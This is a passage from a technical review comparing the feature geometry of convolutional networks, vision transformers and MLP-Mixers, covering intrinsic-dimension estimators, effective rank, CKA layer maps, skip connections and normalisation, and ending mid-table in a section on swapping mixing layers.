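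Some comparisons within the collection hold the architecture fixed. Mahner and colleagues compared 23 ResNet-50 networks trained on the same images for different tasks, and the type of task explained about 60 per cent of the variation in universality. Networks trained to recognise objects and scenes had the most universal dimensions. Training on a larger version of ImageNet made no detectable difference.

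Universality measures what the features represent, not how many directions they fill, because the method gives every model exactly 50 dimensions. A dimension's universality also had almost no correlation (0.01) with how much it contributed to its model's similarity table. A ResNet and a Mixer could therefore share most of their object dimensions and still spread their variance very differently.

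## Whether the three families differ once they are measured alike

The shape of features can be attributed to attention or convolution only if the three families differ consistently. Most studies cover one family or use a different procedure for each. Feng and colleagues found that Jacobian ranks fall with depth in six networks spanning all three families, and also applied a single measure to the final features of the same networks.

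### Classification dimension in six networks

The measure is the classification dimension, the number of principal components of the final features that keeps 95 per cent of the network's accuracy. Feng and colleagues found the principal components of a network's final feature vectors, projected each vector onto the top $k$ of them, and passed the result to the network's own classifier. If $F$ stands for the final features and $P_k$ for the projection, then

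$$\mathrm{ClsDim} = \min\{k : \mathrm{acc}(P_k F) \ge 0.95\,\mathrm{acc}(F)\}.$$

| Network | Family | Channels | Classification dimension | Share of channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | convolution | 512 | 149 | 29% |
| ResNet-50 | convolution | 2,048 | 131 | 6% |
| GluMixer-24 | token-mixing MLP | 384 | 199 | 52% |
| ResMLP-S24 | token-mixing MLP | 384 | 196 | 51% |
| Swin-T | attention in windows | 768 | 344 | 45% |
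| ViT-T | global attention | 192 | 109 | 57% |

The counts do not group by family. The two transformers have the lowest and highest counts, which differ by a factor of three, while the largest gap between a ResNet and a Mixer-type network is a factor of 1.5.

The shares mostly rise as the networks get narrower. From the widest network to the narrowest they are 6, 45, 29, 52, 51 and 57 per cent, with Swin-T the main exception. The ResNets have the lowest shares and so look the most compressed, ResNet-50 by far the most. Part of the link with width is arithmetic. A classifier with 1,000 outputs responds to at most 999 directions in its input, because adding the same number to every score does not change the answer. At least 1,049 of ResNet-50's 2,048 directions therefore cannot affect its answers, whatever its mixing layers do. ViT-T has only 192 directions and may need most of them.

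ResNet-50's low share is also compatible with Godey and colleagues' finding that most convolutional networks look isotropic by mean cosine similarity. A cloud without drift that spreads evenly over 131 of 2,048 axes has a mean cosine of 0 and a share of 6 per cent, while a cloud with strong drift that spreads evenly over all 2,048 axes has a high mean cosine and a high share. ResNet-50 was the exception among their networks, but they computed its cosines from flattened maps rather than from the pooled vector that the classifier takes as input.

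Squaring the cosines before averaging them would make them sensitive to the number of directions too. For vectors $u$ and $u'$ scaled to length 1 and drawn independently,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(u \cdot u')^2\right] = \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}},$$

where $\mathrm{PR}$ is the participation ratio of the scaled vectors, computed without subtracting the mean. The mean squared cosine is about 0.0076 for the cloud with 131 axes and 0.0005 for an even cloud on all 2,048. Any study that has already sampled pairs for the mean cosine could report this number as well.

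The classification dimension describes how much of the high-variance part of the feature space the classifier uses. Feng and colleagues treat it as an estimate of the intrinsic dimension, but the two can differ. If a network placed 1,000 categories at equal steps around a circle, two components would be enough for a linear classifier, because each point lies furthest out in its own direction. The features could still vary in hundreds of weaker directions that the classifier does not need.

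They also looked for categories whose scores depend on the scores of others, and found examples in each family. In ResNet-50, a weighted sum of a few other scores reproduces the score for "hamster", and broccoli has the largest weight, 0.51. In GluMixer-24, the score for the junco, a small bird, is close to −0.92 times the score for "triumphal arch". Some dependence is unavoidable in GluMixer-24 because its 384 channels cannot produce 1,000 independent scores. ResNet-50 has enough channels for independent scores, so its example is better evidence that training leaves directions unused. These are selected cases, so they do not show which family has more dependent categories.

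### Choices that can change the ranking

Even when using the same formula, a researcher has to choose which vectors, how many images and which layers to compare, and the usual choices differ between families.

With 500 images, the flattened final map of ResNet-50 gives 500 points in 100,352 dimensions, so at most 499 directions can show any variance after centring. Taking each position in the same map as a separate point gives 24,500 points in 2,048 dimensions, which raises the limit to 2,048 directions. A comparison between a flattened ResNet map and a transformer's single tokens therefore involves different upper limits on the number of directions that can show variance.

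Before the first block, the class token is the same for every image, so its cloud is a single point and can only spread out, but the average over patches contains information about the image from the start. A rising profile for a class token and a falling one for a ResNet's pooled features could therefore come from the choice of vector alone.

Dividing by width can create a difference or hide one. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (Chung and Kim, 2026) lists the participation ratio divided by the number of dimensions for 26 pretrained image networks. A ResNet-50 trained with Barlow Twins, a method that discourages redundant channels, and a ViT-Base trained with DINO both score 0.11. At their usual widths of 2,048 and 768 dimensions, that score corresponds to about 225 directions for the ResNet-50 and 84 for the ViT-Base.

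Unequal numbers of images can also distort comparisons between families. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) used 500 images at a time from a single ImageNet category for convolutional networks, but 5,000 ImageNet images for vision transformers. By the finite-sample formula of Chun and colleagues, a layer with a true participation ratio of 200 would have a measured ratio of about 143 on 500 images and 192 on 5,000. Images from mixed categories should also spread more widely than images from one. Schulte and Rügamer compared layers within each network, so these differences do not undermine their argument, but their curves cannot be used to rank the families.

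Extra images help neighbour-based estimators much less. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* explains that with $P$ points in $d$ dimensions, the distance between neighbours shrinks only as $P^{-1/d}$. At $d = 50$, roughly the effective dimension the paper cites for ImageNet, ten times as many images bring neighbours only 4.5 per cent closer. Halving the distance would take about $10^{15}$ times as many.

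Features have to be centred in the same way for every network, and how layers are matched matters too. Researchers usually match layers by relative depth, but halfway through a ResNet the grid has already shrunk, while a ViT or Mixer still has its original 196 positions. In transformers, a final normalisation changes the last layer's features abruptly, so measurements taken just before and just after it can differ. Schulte and Rügamer found that the mean cosine of vision transformers hardly varied across layers until the end, where it changed drastically.

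### Why estimates rise when the true dimension cannot

Intrinsic dimension seems to avoid some of these problems, because it does not depend on width and allows for curved surfaces, but Schulte and Rügamer showed that estimates of it do not track the quantity they are meant to measure.

Their argument starts from the pointwise dimension. Let $\mu(B(x,r))$ be the share of the data within distance $r$ of a point $x$. If this share shrinks like $r^d$ as $r$ approaches zero, the dimension at $x$ is $d$:

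$$d_\mu(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}.$$

A layer is Lipschitz if it never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a fixed factor $L$. All points within distance $\rho$ of $x$ then land within distance $r = L\rho$ of the image of $x$. The share of the output within $r$ of that image is therefore at least the share of the input within $\rho$ of $x$, which scales as $\rho^d = (r/L)^d$, where $d$ is the input's dimension. Since $L^{-d}$ is constant, the output's share cannot shrink faster than $r^d$, so the output's dimension cannot exceed $d$.

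Convolutions, linear layers, ReLUs, pooling, skip connections and the usual normalisation layers are Lipschitz. Dot-product attention is Lipschitz only when its inputs are bounded, as they are for images because pixel values have a limited range. The result extends the theorem of Feng and colleagues to data that lie on several separate surfaces of different dimensions, such as one for each category.

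Many studies nevertheless report estimates that rise in the early layers. The estimators are known to underestimate high dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points from balls of known dimension and found that the shortfall of TwoNN and of the related maximum-likelihood estimator grew drastically with the true dimension. This bias must change from layer to layer, because an estimate that always rose and fell with the true dimension could not rise while the true dimension stayed level or fell. That undermines the usual defence that the bias is consistent and so still allows layers to be compared. Estimating each category separately did not remove the early rise in ResNet-34, so the mixture of categories does not cause it.

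The estimators use ratios of distances to neighbours, which suggests that the estimates rise because layers add similar amounts to the distances of near and far neighbours. Suppose a typical image has its two nearest neighbours at distances 10 and 10.5. The TwoNN estimate is $1/\ln(1.05)$, or about 20. If a layer adds 10 to both distances, the estimate becomes $1/\ln(20.5/20)$, or about 40. Multiplying both distances by the same factor would leave the estimate unchanged. In the early layers of three language models, near and far neighbours moved away by similar amounts, the ratios approached 1, and the estimates rose.

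Schulte and Rügamer then looked for a property of the features that followed the same course as the estimates. Width does not, since it is constant in the language models and its profile in convolutional networks looks unrelated to the estimates. Changing the width of the surrounding space also hardly affected the estimates for balls of true dimension 50. The mean cosine between inputs has a different profile. The lengths of the vectors follow the neighbour distances closely, but they mostly fall with depth in convolutional networks, and scaling all the vectors equally does not change the ratios between distances.

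The best match was the entropy of the centred spectrum, whose exponential is the effective rank computed from variances. It rose and fell with the estimates in the language models, the convolutional networks and the vision transformers. This match was judged only by comparing curves by eye, and the two quantities can differ greatly, as they do for a closed curve that winds through 100 dimensions. But with only hundreds or thousands of images, neighbours are so far apart that an estimator may mostly measure how widely the cloud spreads.

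On this reading, the familiar rise and fall in the estimates reflects variance spreading over more directions and then concentrating again. The differences in peak height that Konz and Mazurowski found between datasets are still real differences between clouds, but they are not evidence that a layer creates new degrees of freedom. The fall towards the output could reflect a real loss of dimension, which the theorem permits, but the estimates alone cannot establish it.

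The contradiction holds for the convolutional networks, where the analysis used whole layers, but not for the vision transformers as measured. The theorem covers a layer's complete output, but the transformer measurements used the class token. The class token after a block depends on all the patches before that block as well as on the previous class token, so its true dimension can rise, and it must rise because it starts at zero.

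Second, the strict dimension depends on what happens at arbitrarily small distances, which no dataset samples. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the strict dimension of a language model's features is zero, because there are only countably many possible prompts. Digital photographs are also countable, but Schulte and Rügamer exempt them, arguing that the light in a scene varies continuously. A quantity that is zero for every language model may not be the one researchers want. The estimates could still usefully describe a cloud of features at the scale of the sample, provided that the two clouds being compared have the same sample size.

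### What calibration fixes and what it leaves open

Calibrating a biased estimator against point clouds of known dimension can correct it. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) takes this approach, building on an existing method, DANCo. For each candidate dimension $m$, the new method simulates as many points as the real dataset contains, spread uniformly in an $m$-dimensional ball, and records the distances between neighbours and the angles that pairs of neighbours form at each point. The estimate is the $m$ whose simulated distances and angles best match the real ones. On 24 test surfaces of known dimension, the new method had a mean error of 6.3 per cent, against 11.1 for TwoNN and 18.8 for the maximum-likelihood estimator.

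The angles distort the dimension estimate when feature vectors differ in length. In a low-dimensional, densely sampled cloud, two neighbours are on average 90 degrees apart as seen from the centre point. In a high-dimensional cloud with few points, the angle is about 60 degrees, because all the points are about equally far from one another. If the centre point's vector is longer than its neighbours' vectors, the angle is smaller still. No simulated ball of the relevant size produces angles this small, and the matching procedure then tends to return a dimension that is much too low.

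Huang and colleagues confirmed this on a synthetic cloud with 70 true dimensions whose points had unequal lengths. Matching both the average angle and its spread gave an estimate of 22.8 dimensions, while matching only the spread gave 66.7. When they divided out the unequal lengths, the original procedure gave 71.9.

They then applied both versions to AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, again with 500 images at a time. At the layer where the estimate peaked, the full matching gave 17 to 37, while the version that ignores the average angle gave 115 to 248 for the same activations. The average angle at those layers was between 46 and 53 degrees, well below 60, which supports the higher estimates, though nobody knows the true dimension of these features. The two versions gave similar estimates near the output.

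Schulte and Rügamer propose that a reliable estimator's values should at least not rise from layer to layer, but the calibrated estimator's values still rise in the early layers. Correcting for sample size in a uniform ball is evidently not enough when the real cloud is far from uniform.

The effect of vector length may matter most for comparisons between families. On raw ImageNet photographs of koalas, the two versions of the estimate gave 24.9 and 45.0. After Huang and colleagues subtracted each photograph's mean and divided by its standard deviation, the estimates were 72.2 and 70.0. Layer normalisation, which transformers and Mixers use and standard ResNets do not, does much the same to each feature vector. Estimates of intrinsic dimension could therefore differ between families because their vectors vary in length to different degrees, even if the directions were spread in the same way.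 The study covers only convolutional networks, so the size of this effect across families is unknown.

### Local dimension across four designs

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, applied the same maximum-likelihood estimator to the feature vectors of 20 ConvNeXts, 20 ResNets, 8 ResMLPs and 3 vision transformers for a shared set of photographs. They found no systematic difference in average intrinsic dimension between the four designs, which is the closest thing to a direct answer for published models.

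However, all three vision transformers in the sample are masked autoencoders, whose features have unusually few strong directions, so they cannot represent transformers in general. Model size also affects the measure. Larger ConvNeXts had lower local dimension, with a correlation of −0.76 between dimension and the logarithm of the number of parameters, so a family's average depends on which model sizes are in the sample.

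The families did differ in what their features contain. Yu and colleagues reduced each model's features to 300 principal components and fitted a linear map from one model's features to another's. The maps predicted features much better within a family than between families. Two networks' feature clouds can thus have similar dimensions but arrange the photographs differently.

Models with lower local dimension tended to have higher ImageNet accuracy and to be more similar to the most accurate model, both within ConvNeXt and across all four designs. This relation was strongest when the estimator used small neighbourhoods, and with large ones it weakened and sometimes changed sign. For the comparison across designs, Yu and colleagues used their earlier results to choose a neighbourhood size for each outcome (50 neighbours for accuracy and 1,000 for brain activity). This probably makes the correlations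 look stronger than they would on new models. The result for brain activity is unclear because the main text reports that lower dimension goes with better prediction of brain scans, while an appendix describes the correlation as positive for every subject.

Schulte and Rügamer criticise this estimator, but their theorem compares layers of one network and does not rule out differences between networks. The correlation with accuracy can hold for neighbour distances whether or not those distances measure a true dimension.

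### What global geometry misses

Chung and Kim tested whether an evenly spread cloud helps with a task that requires more than recognising which objects are present. A network sees a query image of simple shapes in a certain arrangement, such as a circle to the left of a square, and must find the same arrangement among several candidate images in entirely different colours. It picks the candidate whose feature vector has the highest cosine similarity with the query's. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

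Only five of the 26 networks beat guessing, and no measure of the feature cloud predicted which ones. The correlation with accuracy was 0.10 for the participation ratio divided by width, 0.11 for an isotropy score (the share of variance outside the first principal component) and 0.02 for the same score computed within small neighbourhoods. Pairs of networks that arranged the test images similarly, as measured by CKA, were not more alike in accuracy either.

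The effective rank of the Jacobian, which measures how a network responds to small changes in its input, did predict accuracy, with a correlation of 0.69. Chung and Kim estimated the 32 largest singular values $\sigma_i$ of the Jacobian from image to final features, then computed the effective rank as $(\sum_i \sigma_i)^2 / \sum_i \sigma_i^2$, averaged over images. The table shows eight of the 26 networks.

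| Network | Training | Participation ratio / width | Isotropy score | Jacobian effective rank | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Barlow Twins | 0.11 | 0.91 | 28.8 | 44.6 |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV | 0.08 | 0.89 | 29.9 | 34.0 |
| ViT-B/14 | DINOv2 | 0.22 | 0.94 | 24.2 | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | MAE | 0.00 | 0.33 | 27.9 | 18.2 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | labels | 0.12 | 0.89 | 14.1 | 16.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | labels | 0.19 | 0.94 | 17.1 | 15.6 |
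| ConvNeXt-Base | labels | 0.00 | 0.22 | 18.7 | 14.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 0.14 | 0.91 | 20.8 | 13.8 |

The isotropy score varies too little across the networks to have predicted much. It lies between 0.89 and 0.94 for 23 of the 26, and the exceptions are two masked autoencoders and ConvNeXt-Base. ConvNeXt-Base and ConvNeXt-Large share a design and both learned from labels, yet the first principal component holds 78 per cent of the variance in the base version and 11 per cent in the large one. This difference is far larger than the one between ConvNeXt-Large and the supervised ViT-Base. Within small neighbourhoods both ConvNeXts score 0.79, so the difference seems to come from a direction that separates distant images.

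Chung and Kim attribute the high Jacobian ranks to the training objective, because methods such as Barlow Twins penalise correlated channels directly. But the three most accurate networks are the only ResNet-50s in the collection, so the effects of objective and architecture are hard to separate here. The third of these networks, trained with SwAV, also has no such penalty. Among the 21 vision transformers alone, the correlation between Jacobian rank and accuracy is about 0.47, calculated from the published figures. In a further test on 13 versions of CLIP, Jacobian rank had a correlation of 0.69 with accuracy on a benchmark of natural images with misleading captions.

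They also computed the Jacobian rank before training and found nearly the same value for every architecture, 30.9 on average with a standard deviation of 1.9. They conclude that the differences between trained networks come from training. However, the measure uses only 32 singular values, so it cannot exceed 32, and most of the untrained networks score above 31. Their ranks may differ a great deal above that limit without the measure showing it. The finding that the rank fell in all 26 networks during training is safer, because the limit can only make the fall look smaller than it was.

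Chung and Kim limit their claim to tasks that depend on arrangement and accept that global geometry is informative for ordinary classification. This is compatible with the results of Yu and colleagues, who measured accuracy on ImageNet. Comparing the shapes of the families' feature clouds would therefore not show which family has the better features.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

A fair comparison needs no new theory, only the same choices for every network:

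1. Train a convolutional network, a vision transformer and a Mixer on the same images with the same objective, optimiser and augmentation, at the same width where possible. Use several random seeds and at least two training recipes for each.
2. Pass the same 10,000 held-out images through all of them. At a true participation ratio of 500, this many images would give about 476, and 1,000 images would give 333.
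3. At each layer, build one cloud from a single randomly chosen position per image and another from the average over all positions. Both clouds then have 10,000 independent points. Measure the class token as a separate cloud.
4. Take the measurements after complete blocks and compare them at equal fractions of the depth. At the end of the network, measure both before and after the final normalisation.
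5. Report drift and spread separately, with the mean cosine for the first and the centred participation ratio and effective rank for the second. Give the number of directions as well as the share of the width, and the share of variance in the first component, which would expose cases like ConvNeXt-Base.
6. If intrinsic dimension is of interest, estimate it for the original vectors and again after scaling them all to the same length. A large change means that the variation in length affects the estimate.
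7. Repeat everything on the untrained networks, with enough singular values for any Jacobian measure to stay clear of its ceiling.

Changing the optimiser can affect the final feature rank more than changing the mixing layer does, as it did in the sharpness-aware experiments. A gap between families should therefore count as an effect of architecture only if it is larger than the variation within each family across seeds and recipes, and has the same sign when the recipe changes.

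## Whether the mixing layer or the parts around it cause the differences

A ResNet-50 and a ViT-Base differ in their grid, normalisation, pooling and skip connections as well as in their mixing layers. Any of these other differences could change the geometry in ways that researchers credit to attention or convolution. Several experiments change one part and hold the rest fixed, but most measure accuracy or the similarity of layers, and few measure how many directions the features fill.

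### Layer maps of transformers and ResNets

Raghu and colleagues used CKA to compare every pair of layers within a network. In vision transformers trained on JFT-300M, similarity was nearly uniform across pairs, and even the lowest and highest layers arranged the images in similar ways. In ResNets, the layers fell into stages, with much lower similarity between early and late layers.

They also found that the lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a transformer's, and the upper half resembled roughly the next third. The transformer's last third did not closely resemble any part of the ResNet, probably because those layers mainly work on the class token, which a ResNet does not have.

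The dimension of the features can change from layer to layer even when the CKA map is uniform. Suppose one layer spreads the images along a single axis with variance 10, and a later layer keeps that axis and adds 100 new directions with variance 0.1 each. The CKA between the two layers is 0.995, although the effective rank has risen from 1 to 20. CKA depends mostly on the strongest directions, so many weak ones hardly affect it.

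The maps also depend on training. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) compares two versions of SwinV2-B, a transformer that coarsens its grid in stages as a ResNet does. It reports that all layers had almost the same structure when the network learned to fill in hidden parts of images, but different structures when it learned from labels. So neither the staged design nor the use of attention determines on its own whether a map is staged or uniform.

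### How much the skip connections carry

To find out why the transformer's layers are so alike, Raghu and colleagues computed the ratio $\lVert z \rVert / \lVert f(z) \rVert$ at each skip connection, where $z$ is a token's vector and $f$ is the attention or MLP branch whose output is added to it. A high ratio means that the branch changes the vector little. The ratios were much higher in a ViT-B/16 than in a ResNet.

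In the first half of the transformer, the class token passed almost unchanged along the skip connections while the branches strongly altered the patch vectors. This pattern reversed in the second half. Dimension can therefore change with depth quite differently for the class token and the patches of the same network.

A simple model shows how strongly the ratio can shape a CKA map. Assume that each branch adds a vector unrelated to its input, that both spread evenly over all directions, and that the input is always $r$ times as long as the addition. The CKA between the first features and those after $n$ branches is then

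$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{r^2}\right)^{-n}.$$

In a 12-layer transformer, which has 24 branches, the similarity between the first and last features is 0.79 with $r = 10$ and 0.08 with $r = 3$. The mixing layer doesn't appear in this formula. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* similarly notes that high similarity between a transformer's layers may partly reflect its residual pathways, and the 2026 study adds that two layers with a high CKA may still encode different features.

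The ratio uses the whole length of the vector, which is a weakness. If drift makes up most of that length, a skip connection can look dominant even though it mainly carries something that all images share.

Raghu and colleagues then trained several vision transformers, each without skip connections in one block. The map split in two at that block. Layers before it resembled one another, as did layers after it, but the two groups had very little in common. Removing the connections from a middle block reduced accuracy by about 4 per cent. The split is good evidence that skip connections produce the uniform map.

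Skip connections are a less certain explanation for the differences between the families, because ResNets have them too. The families differ in how much these connections carry, and a ResNet also shrinks its grid at the start of each later stage, so no connection there can pass the features on unchanged. Skip connections can matter a great deal even when the mixing layer stays the same. *Neural Representations Reveal Distinct Modes of Class Fitting in Residual Convolutional Networks* reports a striking difference between the class representations of ResNets and those of plain convolutional networks, both of which mix positions by convolution.

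### Weakening the skip connections

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning*, a paper at the 2026 CVPR conference, turned the skip connections down gradually instead of removing them. Each layer computes

$$x_{l+1} = \alpha_l x_l + f_l(x_l), \qquad \alpha_l = 1 - \frac{(1-\alpha_{\min})\,l}{L},$$

so the weight $\alpha_l$ falls in a straight line from nearly 1 at the first layer to $\alpha_{\min}$ at the last. They applied it to the connections around both attention and the MLP. With $\alpha_{\min} = 0.6$ and 12 layers, the direct path delivers the input to the end of the network at about 0.2 per cent of its original strength.

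They tested this on a masked autoencoder with a ViT-B/16 encoder, trained on ImageNet. They first classified each image by its 20 nearest neighbours in feature space, which needs no further training, and accuracy rose from 27.4 to 63.9 per cent. With a linear classifier on the same features, accuracy rose less, from 67.8 to 72.7 per cent. When they retrained the whole network with labels, accuracy fell slightly, from 83.6 to 82.9 per cent.

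Besides weakening the skip connections, the study added links from the encoder's layers to the decoder, which reconstructs the pixels, so that fine detail could bypass the last encoder layer. On a 100-category subset of ImageNet, a linear classifier reached 83.6 per cent with both changes, 76.5 with ordinary skip connections, and only 61.5 with weakened skip connections but no links. The gain thus depends on giving the detail another route. In an image generator, where both versions had such links, weakening the skip connections still improved the pictures, so the weakening also contributes.

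Zhang and colleagues also measured the rank of the class token's features. They reported it as an entropy, which ranged from 3.78 to 4.66 for small and base encoders, equivalent to effective ranks of about 44 to 106. The weakened connections gave the lower ranks. Early in training, networks with weaker connections tended to have both lower rank and higher accuracy. Later the relation between connection strength and rank became less exact, perhaps because the branches grew to make up for the weaker connections.

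This result fits the theorem that attention without skip connections loses rank, but the loss here was moderate and the features became more useful. But Zhang and colleagues say their method does not extend easily to contrastive training, which pushes different images apart and so favours a high rank. For comparisons between families, the experiment mainly shows that the effective rank can change substantially while the attention layers keep the same design.

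### What the Mixer can separate

MLP-Mixer is the most informative network for this question because it keeps the parts of a vision transformer around the mixing layer but replaces attention with an MLP that also mixes information across the whole image. Its features should differ from a transformer's if attention itself shapes them, and resemble a transformer's if global mixing or the shared parts do.

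Raghu and colleagues included a preliminary comparison of Mixers with vision transformers and ResNets in an appendix. At every model size, the Mixer's layers fell into two distinct blocks, a small one followed by a larger one. Overall, the Mixers behaved more like vision transformers than like ResNets.

The Mixer's resemblance to a transformer counts against the idea that attention is needed for a transformer-like arrangement of layers. It doesn't settle whether the cause is the parts around the mixing layer or the layer's global reach, since a Mixer shares both with a transformer. The resemblance is also loose, because the Mixer's similarity map splits into two unrelated groups of layers. A standard transformer's map doesn't split this way, but it does when one of the transformer's blocks lacks skip connections. Raghu and colleagues don't explain the Mixer's split, and their appendix covers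 only CKA, not the dimension of the features.

### Pooling and the similarity of positions

Pooling is easier to isolate, because the same transformer can classify from a class token or from an average over positions. Raghu and colleagues trained both versions and used CKA to measure the similarity between single tokens in the last block and single patches of the input image. Most tokens in the class-token version were most similar to the patch at their own location, but this similarity was much weaker with averaging, as it was in a ResNet, which also averages.

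Raghu and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on each token separately. In the transformer with a class token, the patch tokens did poorly because each mainly described its own part of the image. In the version that averages its tokens, a single token from the highest layer did about as well as all the tokens together. They suggest that all the late tokens in such a network learn similar, global features.

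Both versions use self-attention, but the readout affects over-smoothing by changing how similar the positions are at the last layer. Averaging sends every position the same gradient directly from the loss, whereas a class token can collect the information needed for the output while the patch features stay local. If positions are more similar in a Mixer than in a standard transformer, the cause may therefore be the Mixer's averaging.

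### Normalisation and rank

*Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* gives the best theoretical result on normalisation, though only for networks with random weights. Without normalisation, a deep linear network sends all inputs towards a single line, and the paper proves that this happens even with skip connections, unless the branches shrink as the network gets deeper. With batch normalisation, the number of singular values of the feature matrix for a batch that stay clearly above zero is at least proportional to the square root of the width, at any depth.

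To see why, suppose a two-channel cloud has variances of 8 and 1 along its principal axes. If those axes coincide with the channels, batch normalisation divides each channel by its standard deviation and the cloud ends up with equal variance in every direction. If the long axis runs diagonally between the channels, both channels already have the same variance, so the division leaves the cloud's shape unchanged. Random weights turn the cloud to a new angle at every layer, so over many layers the long axis often leans towards one channel, and the division shortens it relative to the other axis. The paper therefore describes batch normalisation as a computationally light approximation to whitening, which would equalise the variance along every axis.

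The proof assumes a linear network, random weights drawn in the standard way and inputs of full rank. In experiments, the pattern also appeared in networks with ReLUs. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, networks without normalisation hardly learned beyond ten layers, while normalised ones lost only a little training accuracy at 32 layers. A short pre-training step that raised the rank let deep networks learn without normalisation. Poorly chosen starting weights removed much of batch normalisation's advantage.

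Two details limit how far the theorem explains differences between image networks. It is about the features of different inputs, so it does not directly show whether features at different positions within one image become alike. It also uses a simplified batch normalisation that leaves out mean subtraction, the step that removes drift.

ConvNeXt, the usual counter-example, has features with a low mean cosine although it uses layer normalisation, so a network can avoid drift without batch normalisation. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which says only that batch normalisation is enough to preserve rank.

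Normalisation can also change what a mixing layer learns. Liu and colleagues point out that MLP-Mixer and ResMLP are almost identical except for their normalisation, yet their learned mixing weights differ vastly, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

### Networks that never learn to mix positions

The learned weights of the mixing layer may matter less than those of the layers around it. In *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025) split each convolution of a ResNet into a depthwise filter, which mixes positions, and a 1 by 1 convolution, which mixes channels. They froze the depthwise filters at their random starting values and trained the rest. Accuracy came close to that of the fully trained network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the gap closed as the networks got wider. Freezing the channel mixing and training only the spatial filters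 gave far worse results.

The ResNet experiment limits learned spatial filtering less than it seems to. Each channel had nine random 3 by 3 filters, and any 3 by 3 filter is a weighted sum of nine random ones. If no nonlinear function separates these filters from the trained channel weights, the weights can build whatever spatial filters they need. This cannot fully explain the network's accuracy, though, because accuracy dropped sharply when every channel used the same nine random filters, which the channel weights could combine just as freely.

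ConvMixer is a cleaner test because it has a single 8 by 8 filter per channel, so the next layer can't combine the filters it receives into an arbitrary one. Networks with frozen random filters also came close to fully trained ones here, even on ImageNet.

Some mixing is still necessary. When Cazenavette and colleagues replaced the ResNet's filters with identity filters, which pass each position on unchanged, accuracy collapsed. Networks with a transformer-style body lose much less accuracy without mixing. *RIFormer* (2023) reports that a 12-million-parameter network reached 75.0 per cent on ImageNet with average pooling as its mixing layer and 72.3 with no mixing layer. The grid in that network still shrinks in stages, which may let some information pass between positions. *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* (2022) reports 68.2 per cent for a small network with a constant grid and no mixing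 layers, and 75.4 when four convolutional layers were placed at the start. Random mixing in the last two stages of a staged network was consistently better than none.

Yu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision*, concluded that transformers and Mixers perform well mainly because of the architecture they share around the mixing layer. Their network, which mixes tokens by simple pooling, outperformed both DeiT and ResMLP. But these results all concern accuracy, and none of the studies in this group measured the shape of the features. A network with frozen filters might match the accuracy of one with learned filters but have a different effective rank. The frozen-filter ResNets did differ in that, without special training, they were more robust to small input changes designed to fool them.

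### Merging attention with the channel-mixing MLP

A transformer block keeps attention and channel mixing apart, and this split is also a design choice. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers*, merged the two by applying a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to the values inside attention:

$$y_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, \sigma(W_V x_j),$$

followed by the usual output matrix. When a position attends only to itself, this is an ordinary channel-mixing MLP. When the values are close to zero, $\sigma$ is nearly linear and the layer behaves like standard attention. Their network, uViT, stacks these merged layers and has no separate MLPs.

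On ImageNet, the small uViT scored 67.1 per cent, against 53.6 for a standard transformer with about as many parameters. The uViT's lead was only 0.7 points at the base size, and the standard transformer led by 0.2 at the large size. Kim and colleagues conclude that the split hinders small models. But DeiT-S, which has the same depth and width as their small transformer, reaches almost 80 per cent with a better training recipe, so the 13-point gap may mainly reflect how the two designs perform with a weak recipe. The small uViT is also wider, with 640 channels instead of 384.

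Their rank measurement bears more directly on geometry. They compared uViT with the same network without $\sigma$, which is a transformer made only of attention layers, and counted how many principal components of the class token hold 95 per cent of the variance. Converted from shares of the width, the counts are:

| Depth and width | Data | Attention only | With $\sigma$ (uViT) | Gain in accuracy (points) |
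|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers, 128 channels | CIFAR-10 | 48 | 49 | 5.7 |
| 6 layers, 160 channels | CIFAR-10 | 57 | 59 | 6.6 |
| 12 layers, 128 channels | CIFAR-10 | 55 | 57 | 5.5 |
| 6 layers, 128 channels | CIFAR-100 | 52 | 65 | 7.6 |
| 6 layers, 160 channels | CIFAR-100 | 74 | 81 | 7.1 |
| 12 layers, 128 channels | CIFAR-100 | 75 | 75 | 5.9 |

Kim and colleagues read this as evidence that the nonlinearity preserves rank, as MLPs do. The differences are mostly small, and in the last row accuracy rose by 5.9 points while the count did not change. The test also uses the wrong vectors for rank collapse, since the class token supplies a single vector per image. Kim and colleagues do not report the rank of a standard transformer, so the comparison can't show whether keeping attention and MLPs apart changes the features' dimension.

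### One body, several mixing layers

A direct test would keep one network body and one training recipe, swap only the mixing layer, and measure the geometry at every layer. *Demystify Transformers & Convolutions in Modern Image Deep Networks* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2022) already made the swap, putting five mixing layers into the same four-stage body with transformer-style blocks and training each at four sizes on ImageNet. The best and worst differed in accuracy by 3.0 points at the smallest size and by 1.0 to 1.2 points at the others. Much of the advantage reported for newer mixing layers came from the body around them. For example, Halo attention, an early form of window attention, scored 2.5 points higher in the shared block than in its original ResNet-style block.

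The effect of the mixing layer also depended on the block. Hu and colleagues put the same layers into a ConvNeXt-style block, which has one skip connection around the mixing layer and the MLP together, instead of one around each. At the small size, with about 50 million parameters, ImageNet accuracy was:

| Mixing layer | Transformer-style block (%) | ConvNeXt-style block (%) |
|---|---|---|
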